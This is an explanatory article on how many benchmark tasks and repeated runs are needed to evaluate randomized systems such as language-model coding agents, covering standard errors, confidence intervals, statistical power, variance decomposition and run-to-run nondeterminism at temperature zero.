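# How many benchmark tasks and repeated runs are needed to evaluate a randomized system

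## What do the number of tasks and the number of runs control?

A benchmark is a collection of tasks on which people score a system, usually to compare it with another one. Many of these systems are randomized. A stochastic search algorithm makes random moves, a fuzzer feeds random inputs to a program to try to crash it, a trained policy may choose its actions partly by chance, and a language-model agent draws each piece of its output from a probability distribution. The score of such a system may change if it runs again on the same tasks or if it runs on a different set of equally hard ones. A benchmark score is therefore a measurement with some error, and the size of the error depends on how many tasks there are and how often the system runs on each. The statistical methods for calculating this error date from the 1920s and 1930s.

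A program-repair agent is a language model that reads a bug report, edits the code and submits the result to automatic tests. It scores 1 on a task if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and its score on the same task can change from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B, both on the same task from Django, a framework for building websites. The model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, was set to zero. In theory, that removes chance altogether. The two runs produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, then differed in a turn of phrase. In one run, the agent went on to search a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right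 place and passed the tests.

A task is one benchmark instance, here one bug. A run is one execution of the system on a task, with fresh randomness. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator and so fixes the random choices it controls. A program that takes all its randomness from one generator repeats itself exactly if it gets the same seed, so repeating it with the old seed does not count as a new run. For language models, the seed controls only part of the variation between runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) lists hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation alongside the random sampling of words. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the differences at temperature zero to factors such as floating-point precision, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests.

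### From one run to a standard error

Suppose the agent passes a single run on a randomly chosen bug of a certain kind with probability 0.5. The run scores 0 or 1, the average score is 0.5, and either score is 0.5 away from the average. The variance is the average squared distance from the average, which is 0.5² = 0.25. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance, which is 0.5, or 50 percentage points. These values are the same whether the agent has an even chance on every bug or always fixes half of them and never the other half. For an agent that passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward either end, to 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%.

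People report averages rather than single scores of 0 or 1, and averages vary less. With one run on each of two tasks, the agent can fail both, pass only the first, pass only the second or pass both. These four cases are equally likely and give averages of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The squared distances from 0.5 are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, so the variance of the average is 0.125, half that of a single run. With four tasks, the variance drops to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to 0.25, which is half the standard deviation of a single run.

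The same happens with any number n of independent observations, meaning observations where the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. Write each observation as its expected value plus a deviation. The variance of the sum is the average of the squared total deviation, and multiplying out that square gives two kinds of terms. Each deviation times itself averages σ². Each deviation times a different one averages zero, because the two are independent and each averages zero on its own. So the sum of n observations has variance nσ². The mean is the sum divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of that is

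standard error = σ/√n

The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate, such as an average score, would have if the whole experiment were repeated many times. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size n, so halving it takes four times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much.

For pass/fail scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to these methods for people who test language models, gives the standard error as √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), using the observed average s̄ in place of the unknown p. For the repair agent, with one run per task and half of the runs correct, the formula gives the following.

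| Tasks, one run each | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 40.2% to 59.8% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 45.6% to 54.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 47.8% to 52.2% |

Going from 100 tasks to 500 reduces the standard error by 2.8 percentage points, while adding another 1,500 reduces it by only 1.1 more. An agent that passes 90% of its tasks has a smaller standard error, 3.0 points on 100 tasks, but adding tasks reduces it by the same proportion.

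### Reading a 95% confidence interval

The last column of the table relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations tend to follow a bell curve, the normal distribution, even when each observation is only a zero or a one. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center, so the observed average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true average about 95% of the time. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed average gives the 95% confidence interval. The true average here is the agent's average score over the whole pool of bugs from which the tasks came. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short summary of Miller's paper, calls this pool the "question universe".

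The 95% in a 95% confidence interval applies to a long sequence of intervals, not to any single one, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If a thousand teams each drew their own 100 bugs, ran the agent and computed an interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true score. No team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of the roughly 50 that missed. The 95% rate also holds only if the assumptions behind the interval, including independence, are met.

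Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, and found persistent misinterpretations in every group. One frequent error was to believe that a computed interval has a 95% probability of holding the true value. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, regards the distinction between this reading and the long-run meaning as pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions. That is reasonable for someone who is only reading a chart, but the long-run meaning is the useful one for planning an evaluation, because the planner chooses a procedure before there are any data and wants to know how often it will go wrong.

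Arawjo criticizes AI companies for a cruder mistake. When they draw error bars, they mostly draw one standard error in each direction, often without a label. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide. For the repair agent on 100 tasks, the one-standard-error bar would run from 45% to 55%, while the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

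### Is the new version better?

Suppose the developers change the agent. The old version passed 50 of 100 tasks, and the new version passed 56 of another 100. (Comparing both versions on the same tasks is usually more precise, but separate tasks keep the arithmetic simple.) The new version may have scored six points higher because it is better, because its tasks happened to include easier bugs, or because its runs happened to go well.

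A hypothesis test starts from the null hypothesis, here that both versions have the same expected score, and measures how surprising the observed difference would be if that were true. The variances of two independent averages add up, even when one average is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.071, or 7.1 points. The observed difference of six points is 0.85 of a standard error. By the usual rule, a difference is "statistically significant" only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, which here means about 14 points, so this difference is not significant.

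The p-value expresses the same result on a different scale, as the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. For the two versions of the agent, it is about 0.40. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading this as a 40% probability that the versions are equally good, or taking a non-significant result as proof of no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the new version's advantage runs from about −8 to +20 points, so a large improvement and a modest decline are both still possible.

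A test can make two kinds of error. A false positive is finding a difference where none exists, and the test's threshold sets the long-run rate of this error, α. A threshold of 1.96 standard errors gives α = 0.05, or one false positive in twenty comparisons of equally good systems. The other error is missing a real difference, and its rate, β, depends on the size of that difference. Power, 1 − β, is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built their theory of testing around such long-run error rates, as Lytsy and colleagues recount, and Neyman later introduced the confidence interval on the same basis.

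The experiment in the example has very low statistical power. If the new version truly is six points better, the observed difference would vary around six points with a standard deviation of 7.1 over many repetitions of the experiment, and it would have to exceed 14 points to count as significant. That happens in roughly 14% of repetitions, so the developers would miss a real six-point improvement about six times out of seven. They could have known this before running anything.

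### How many observations does a difference need?

Reversing the same reasoning gives the sample size. Let V be the variance of one observation of the difference between the systems, and let n be the number of observations. By the square-root law, the average difference has standard error √(V/n). Let δ be the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the developers want to detect with the chosen power.

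The test needs a threshold first. To keep false positives at the rate α, the observed average difference must exceed

c = z_α/2 · √(V/n)

where z_α/2 is the value that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) exceeds with probability α/2. The division by two is there because a false positive can favor either system. For α = 0.05 the value is 1.96.

Next comes the power. If the true difference is δ, the observed difference scatters around δ with the same standard error. It will exceed the threshold with probability 1 − β if the threshold lies z_β standard errors below δ:

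c = δ − z_β · √(V/n)

For 80% power z_β is 0.84, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. Both equations describe the same threshold, so their right-hand sides are equal, and collecting the terms gives

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) · √(V/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n produces the planning relation:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² V/δ²

Miller derives this result in this way, by considering a single borderline measurement from both sides. Bjarnason and colleagues get the same result by requiring the expected test statistic to exceed the threshold by z_β. Both derivations leave out the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is negligible at any power worth planning for.

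With α = 0.05 and 80% power, the multiplier is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. Raising power to 90% increases it to 10.5, while keeping 80% power and lowering α to 0.01 increases it to 11.7. These choices matter less than δ, because detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many observations.

By the third equation, a design has 80% power to detect a true difference only if that difference is at least 2.8 times its standard error. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, which is the threshold for significance, the observed difference will fall short of the threshold half the time.

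V depends on the design. With two independent groups, such as two versions of the agent, each tested on its own tasks, one observation of the difference is one score from the first group minus one score from the second. If both groups have the same variance σ², then V = 2σ², and the relation becomes n = 15.7 σ²/δ² at the usual settings, where n is the size of each group, so the whole experiment is twice as large. For the repair agent, σ² is about 0.25.

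| True difference to detect (points) | Tasks for each version, one run each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 393 |
| 6 | 1,091 |
| 5 | 1,570 |
| 2 | 9,812 |
| 1 | 39,245 |

The developers had 100 tasks for each version and needed nearly eleven times as many. Almost no benchmark is large enough to detect differences of one or two points with this design, which is one reason to look for designs with a smaller V.

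Assuming equal variances causes little error when p is near 50%, because p(1 − p) barely changes there, but it matters more near 0% or 100%. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives a formula that uses a separate variance for each rate. In its example, a manager wants to detect a rise in a product line's defect rate from 10% to 20%. He tests only for an increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the change, and needs to inspect at least 102 items. V is σ² rather than 2σ² because he compares one group with a fixed standard. Using the variance at 10% throughout would have given about 77 items, and using the variance at 20% would have given about 137. The same calculation applies to detecting a rise in an agent's failure rate from 10% to 20%.

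### What n counts

The planning relation works for any kind of observation, as long as V and n refer to the same kind. Miller applies it to tasks. When two systems face the same tasks and V is 1/9, detecting a three-point difference takes 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 tasks, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The relation can also be applied to repetitions of a whole benchmark, which Bjarnason and colleagues count. They ran their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the median standard deviation of the total score between repetitions was 1.5 points. Detecting a two-point difference then takes 15.7 × 1.5²/2² = 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs per task for each agent. A one-point difference takes 36 runs.

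Nine repetitions are far fewer than the 9,812 tasks in the table above, partly because each repetition already contains 500 scores. The nine repetitions also address a narrower question, which agent does better on those particular 500 bugs, so chance in the choice of bugs adds no uncertainty.

Counting repeated runs as if they were new tasks can make a difference look statistically significant when the evidence doesn't support it. The *n* in σ/√n counts independent observations, and repeated runs on one task are not independent draws from the pool of tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, where every repetition gives identical results. The repetitions add no evidence, but an analyst who counts each one as a new observation can bring the p-value as close to zero as they like by adding more. Suppose the two versions of the repair agent pass 50 and 56 of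 100 tasks, and all ten runs of each version give identical results. If the analyst enters the results as 1,000 observations per version, the p-value for the same six-point difference falls from 0.40 to 0.007.

An evaluation has two sample sizes, the number of tasks N and the number of runs per task R, and the system runs N × R times in all. Evaluators often use more runs per task when they have fewer tasks. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse*, in the fall of 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score for language models, used ten runs for each of the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME25 and one run for each of the more than 12,000 tasks in MMLU Pro. Adding tasks averages out both the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark and the luck of how each run goes, whereas adding runs on the same tasks averages out only the luck of the runs. This is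 why Zhou and Wen (2026), who tested 16 language models on 99 programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that no number of repetitions could narrow their confidence intervals by more than 23%, although four times as many problems would cut them in half.

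## Does the error bar cover these tasks or all tasks of their kind?

Luck in the choice of tasks counts as error only when a claim extends beyond the tasks in the benchmark. The fixed-benchmark target is the system's expected score on exactly those tasks, the average it would approach over endless runs. The task-population target is its expected score on all tasks of the kind the benchmark represents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The same average score estimates both targets, but its standard error is different for each.

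In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. B is certainly better on those 100 questions, because another run would give the same result. On a new set of 100 equally good questions, either model's count would vary with a standard deviation of about five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence about which model would win. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work of Keller and colleagues, some pairs of real language models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

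### Which claims need which target?

The fixed-benchmark target is the right one when the tasks matter in themselves. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the examples of reporting performance on a published benchmark and auditing a fixed collection, such as a bank of exam questions. Another example is a company with a list of 200 requests its system must handle. If the company repeated the evaluation, it would use the same 200 requests, so the differences in difficulty between them add no sampling error.

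A claim about ability needs an error bar that covers all tasks of the kind. A firm choosing a repair agent will use it on its own bugs, none of which are in the benchmark.

Researchers disagree about whether a comparison between systems concerns only the benchmark's tasks or all tasks of their kind. Ye treats a comparison of two models on the same problems as a claim about those problems only. Wang argues that most evaluations are about an underlying ability, and that the fixed set is enough only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or an attempt on particular open problems. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, reports confidence intervals that include only the variation between runs, so Wang calls them incorrect.

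The wording of the conclusion usually determines which interval it needs. An interval for the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified is enough to support "B does better than A on SWE-bench Verified", but "B is better than A at fixing bugs" is about a whole population of bugs and needs the wider interval. Most leaderboard readers probably want to know about bug fixing in general, which is a good reason to report the wider interval, or both intervals with labels.

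### Splitting the variance in two

Let p_i be the system's expected score on task i, and let μ be the average of p_i over the task population. The score of a single run on a randomly chosen task can differ from μ because the task is easier or harder than average, and because the run went better or worse than usual for that task:

score − μ = (p_i − μ) + (score − p_i)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance. The cross term disappears, because on any given task p_i − μ is a constant and score − p_i averages to zero over runs. What remains is the law of total variance:

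variance of one score = σ_b² + σ_w²

The between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of p_i across tasks. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the variance of a run's score on a single task, averaged over tasks.

Now let the system run R times on each task. All R runs share the same p_i, so averaging them leaves σ_b² as it was. Their deviations from p_i are independent of each other, so the within-task part shrinks to σ_w²/R. Averaging over N independently drawn tasks then divides the whole sum by N:

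task population: variance of the average score = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/N

For the fixed benchmark, the p_i are constants. A repetition of the experiment would use the same tasks, so σ_b² drops out:

fixed benchmark: variance of the average score = σ_w²/(NR)

(Strictly, σ_w² is here the average over the benchmark's own tasks rather than over the population.)

For pass/fail scores, σ_w² is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), and the two variances add up to μ(1 − μ). For an agent that averages 50%, the total is 0.25, but the split between the two variances can differ widely from one agent to another. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for three such agents on 100 tasks with ten runs each. The even spread of difficulty in the middle row is an example from Miller.

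| Agent | σ_b² | σ_w² | Task population | Fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 0 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chances spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Always passes half the tasks, never the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

With one run per task, nothing in their scores distinguishes the three agents. It takes repeated runs to find out which kind one has.

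NIST describes a milder contrast in real data. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One part has word problems about small tables, and the other has questions about whether logical statements are valid. The models' results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem than their results on the logic problems did, but varied more from one problem to the next.

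### A worked example with 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues found that one of their agents averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks, and that its whole-benchmark score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from one run to the next. The calculation below uses these two figures but is not theirs.

The tasks stayed the same between runs, so the 1.5 points come from within-task variance alone. With R = 1, the fixed-benchmark formula gives 0.015² = σ_w²/500, and therefore

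σ_w² ≈ 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125

The scores are pass/fail, so the total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. Subtracting leaves

σ_b² ≈ 0.226 − 0.1125 ≈ 0.113

The choice of task and the luck of the run contribute about equally to a single score. If the observed average is 34.4% in each case, the formulas give these standard errors, in points, and 95% confidence intervals:

| Runs per task | Population standard error | Population interval | Fixed-benchmark standard error | Fixed-benchmark interval |
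|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 30.2% to 38.6% | 1.5 | 31.5% to 37.3% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 31.3% to 37.5% | 0.47 | 33.5% to 35.3% |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 31.5% to 37.3% | 0 | 34.4% exactly |

Ten runs reduce the fixed-benchmark standard error by more than two thirds. They reduce the population standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6, and no number of further runs can bring it below 1.5. (This floor equals the one-run error for the fixed benchmark only because the two variances happen to be almost the same.)

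The split between the variances is a rough estimate because it relies on a standard deviation calculated from only ten whole-benchmark scores. If such scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation, estimated at 1.5 points, runs from about 1.0 to 2.7. If the true value were 1.0, σ_w² would be only 0.05, and the population standard error with ten runs would be 1.9 points instead of 1.6. The standard error with one run would still be 2.1 points, because it depends only on the average score.

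When results are available for each task, Wang recommends computing the variance between runs on each task and then averaging over tasks. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks with five runs each, where every run was a coin flip, the estimate from whole-benchmark scores had about 500 times the variance of the task-by-task estimate.

### Pooling all the runs into one sample

Pooling treats all NR scores as one binomial sample, meaning independent trials with the same chance of success. For the agent above, with ten runs per task, the pooled standard error is √(0.226/5,000), or 0.67 points. This is too small for the task population, where the correct figure is 1.6 points, and too large for the fixed benchmark, where it is 0.47.

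It is too small for the task population because runs on the same task resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures how much:

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

This is the correlation between two runs on the same randomly chosen task. It is 0 if the system has the same chance on every task and 1 if its runs on a task always agree. Dividing the correct population variance by the pooled variance gives

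[(σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/N] ÷ [(σ_b² + σ_w²)/(NR)] = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. The agent's ρ is about 0.50, so with ten runs per task its design effect is 5.5. Its 5,000 runs give about as much information on the task population as one run on each of 900 tasks. The pooled interval is therefore too narrow by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3.

For the fixed benchmark, the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), because it includes σ_b², the variance from differences in difficulty between tasks. Those differences add no error when the tasks are fixed. The factor is 1.4 for the agent and does not depend on the number of runs.

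Zhou and Wen measured both errors on real models. In March 2026, they took the 100 most recent public problems on LeetCode, a site for practicing programming, and dropped one because a batch of requests about it went unanswered. Sixteen models from five providers each wrote Python solutions to the remaining 99 problems, five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 runs. A run scored 1 only if LeetCode's judge accepted the program. The interval results below are for the detailed prompt, and the medians exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the experimenters' control.

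For the task population, Zhou and Wen used a two-level bootstrap. A computer draws 99 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, then draws five runs from each of those tasks in the same way and recomputes the score. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the interval. These intervals were a median of 2.05 times as wide as the pooled ones. For the fixed benchmark, Zhou and Wen used σ_w²/(NR), and the pooled intervals turned out to be a median of 1.96 times too wide. Three of the models show the range (widths of the 95% intervals are in points):

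| Model | Score | ρ | Pooled | Task population | Fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

The correlations are high because a model's runs rarely disagreed. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

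The formulas predict both medians. With five runs and the median ρ of 0.744, the pooled interval should be too narrow for the task population by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.744), or 1.99, and too wide for the fixed benchmark by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.744), or 1.98. Both factors are close to 2 by coincidence. With ten runs and the same ρ, the first would be 2.8 and the second would still be about 2.

Zhou and Wen also simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models, so they knew the true scores. The pooled 95% intervals contained the population score in only 60% to 72% of the datasets, but contained the fixed-benchmark score in nearly all of them. The two-level bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the population score about 95% of the time. Using the fixed-benchmark interval for a claim about the population was the worst mistake, because that interval contained the population score in only 12%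 to 48% of the datasets.

The same bootstrap, with the same drawn tasks for every model, could not statistically separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. These included both neighboring pairs among the top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%. The other three pairs each differed by about seven points or more.

Those 12 pairs are unresolved when the error bar covers all tasks of this kind. An error bar that covers only these 99 problems has variance σ_w²/(NR) and, using Zhou and Wen's published variances, it separates nine of the 15 pairs, one of them only barely. They do not report this count; it is calculated from their figures. The same runs therefore support nine claims that one model does better than its neighbor on these 99 problems, but only three that it does better on problems like these in general.

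### Are benchmark tasks a random sample of anything?

The population formula assumes the tasks are a random sample, but benchmark makers rarely sample at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% relied on it entirely. Another 12.3% took all their tasks from whatever datasets were at hand, and a further 27.0% took some of them that way.

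Such a collection can be biased. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. An interval calculated from AIME problems does not include this error, and adding more AIME problems does not reduce it.

Zhou and Wen built their benchmark from every eligible problem in one period instead of sampling. They therefore call it an idealization to treat those problems as a sample from a larger population, and they also report intervals that cover only the benchmark itself. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) is stricter about a related question, whether leaderboard results can support claims about future submissions. It allows such claims only with a defined list to sample from or a defensible reason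 to treat the entries as interchangeable.

One option is to make no claim about a wider population of tasks. *PaintBench* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, treats its list of editing operations as fixed, so its intervals cover only the variation from drawing different problems within each operation. This avoids overclaiming, but it doesn't show how a system will do on other kinds of work.

Psychologists and linguists faced the same problem decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes Herbert Clark's 1973 thought experiment about what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Two experimenters each pick their own nouns and verbs and test people on them. Each finds a statistically significant difference between nouns and verbs, but the result may hold only for the words that experimenter picked. Testing more people on the same words would not fix this, just as more runs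 on the same tasks would not. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), researchers in the field have since moved to statistical models that count variation between words or other items as a source of error.

Likewise, leaving out σ_b² because a benchmark's tasks are a poor sample would narrow the interval exactly when there is more reason for doubt. It makes more sense to keep σ_b² and remember that the interval doesn't account for any bias in how people chose the tasks.

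It also helps to state which population of tasks the interval covers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats each benchmark's tasks as draws from the process its makers use to construct and grade tasks, so the interval covers other tasks that the same process might have produced. The paper points out that this does not show that a benchmark represents all real-world uses.

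The choice of population can change the standard error considerably. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied benchmarks where several tasks share a source. GSM-Symbolic, for example, uses a template to produce many variants of each school mathematics problem. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 templates instead of from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

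All the tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 Python repositories. If the population is bugs from those 12 projects, the worked example's one-run standard error of 2.1 points still applies. If the population is bugs in Python projects generally, the design effect applies again, with tasks per repository in place of runs per task. The correlation between tasks from the same repository is much weaker than for the templates (Qiu's median estimate across public submissions is 0.034), but each repository supplies many tasks. If the 500 tasks were spread evenly, with about 42 from each repository, the design effect would be 1 + 41 × 0.034, or 2.4, and the standard error would rise from 2.1 to about 3.3 points. The actual spread is uneven, with only three repositories supplying 40 tasks or more, which makes the error larger still.

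## How much do scores vary from run to run?

An evaluator can measure the within-task variance of a finished system by rerunning it on the same tasks without changing anything. Retraining the model between runs would add another source of variation. Bjarnason and colleagues did this for coding agents by rerunning them, unchanged, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

They used three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after extra training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model with 123 billion parameters. Each model ran in two scaffolds, which makes six agents. A scaffold is the program that carries out a model's commands and feeds back the results. The researchers wrote a minimal one, nano-agent. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model. Each agent ran ten times per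 task at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 runs. The spread in the table is the highest of the ten whole-benchmark scores minus the lowest, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature: average | Standard deviation | Spread | Temperature zero: average | Standard deviation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
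| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

The spreads range from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Someone who ran Devstral-2 once in nano-agent at temperature zero could have reported anything from 60.6% to 66.6%. But the spread grows with the number of runs, because each run is another chance of an extreme score. Ten draws from a bell curve span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, while two span only 1.1. The standard deviation is therefore better for comparing studies. Its median across the 12 configurations is 1.5 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues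 cite separate work by Shen and colleagues (2026) with a median of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

When scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Developers who rerun an unchanged agent will see its score move by two points or more about a third of the time, and by three or more about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues note that many papers claim improvements of this size from a single run per task.

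### Which tasks cause the variation?

Many benchmark tasks contribute little to the variation in scores between runs because their results rarely change. In five runs at the usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym passed 15.5% of the tasks every time and failed 47.1% every time. The other 37.4% had mixed results. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, 27.1% of tasks had mixed results.

These shares provide another way to check the standard deviations in the table. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its five runs disagree with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. This equals 5q(1 − q), where q = p(1 − p) is the variance of one run on that task. For DeepSWE-preview, the average of this expression over tasks is 0.374. Because q lies between 0 and 0.25, the average q must be between 0.075 and 0.100. Dividing by 500 tasks and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points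 for the whole benchmark, close to the measured 1.5. The same steps give 1.0 to 1.2 points for Devstral-2, against a measured 1.1. Independent chance variation on individual tasks can therefore explain nearly all of the variation in scores. There is little sign that some runs went well or badly as a whole.

In other benchmarks too, some tasks give the same result in every run and others don't. *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, ran one configuration of GLM-5.1 five times, choosing a mid-range model because it was expected to be unstable. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed a formal check in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 gave mixed results. The benchmark's overall quality index still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, because it combines the formal check with graded judgments. By the formula above, a plain pass rate on the same cases would have had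 a standard deviation of about six points, so a standard deviation in points is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

The agents in the table are weak by current standards, and stronger ones can be more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra model at its low effort setting on 50 computer-use tasks, with five seeds. Astra got full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on the remaining six in none. The average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The same standard deviation would result if four runs scored the same and the fifth failed both of the unstable tasks, losing two points on each. With so few tasks, even a very consistent agent can have a standard deviation as large as those in the table.

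### How a small difference grows

A language model produces one token at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it. Once two runs differ by a single token, the probabilities for every later token can differ too. The model may then issue a different command and get a different result, which the scaffold adds to the text for the next step. In the Django example, a small difference in wording led one run to fail and the other to pass in this way.

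Runs usually diverge early, with the median point of divergence in the first 1% of the run for every model and temperature setting below. Bjarnason and colleagues identified the first token at which pairs of runs in nano-agent differed. At the usual temperatures, the median was token 5 for DeepSWE-preview, 9 for Qwen3-32B and 115 for Devstral-2. At temperature zero, the medians were 56, 32 and 212, respectively.

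The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths to test this. An early difference in wording often has no effect on the result. DeepSWE-preview's runs diverge after a few tokens, yet in R2E-Gym all five runs had the same pass or fail result on 62.6% of tasks.

### Why does temperature zero leave variation?

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so two runs should be identical if the computer calculates exactly the same probabilities both times. In practice, it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

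Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token. If two tokens are almost tied, a slight change in their probabilities from rounding may change which one the model picks.

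Thinking Machines found that this variation comes mainly from changes in batch size. Servers process requests from many users together, in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, which can change the output. Users cannot control how many other people are sending requests, so from their side the output varies at random. When a server receives exactly the same set of requests, the usual software for generating text gives exactly the same output. The unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish is therefore not the main cause, though it is a common explanation.

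Thinking Machines sent the same short request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. The fix slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

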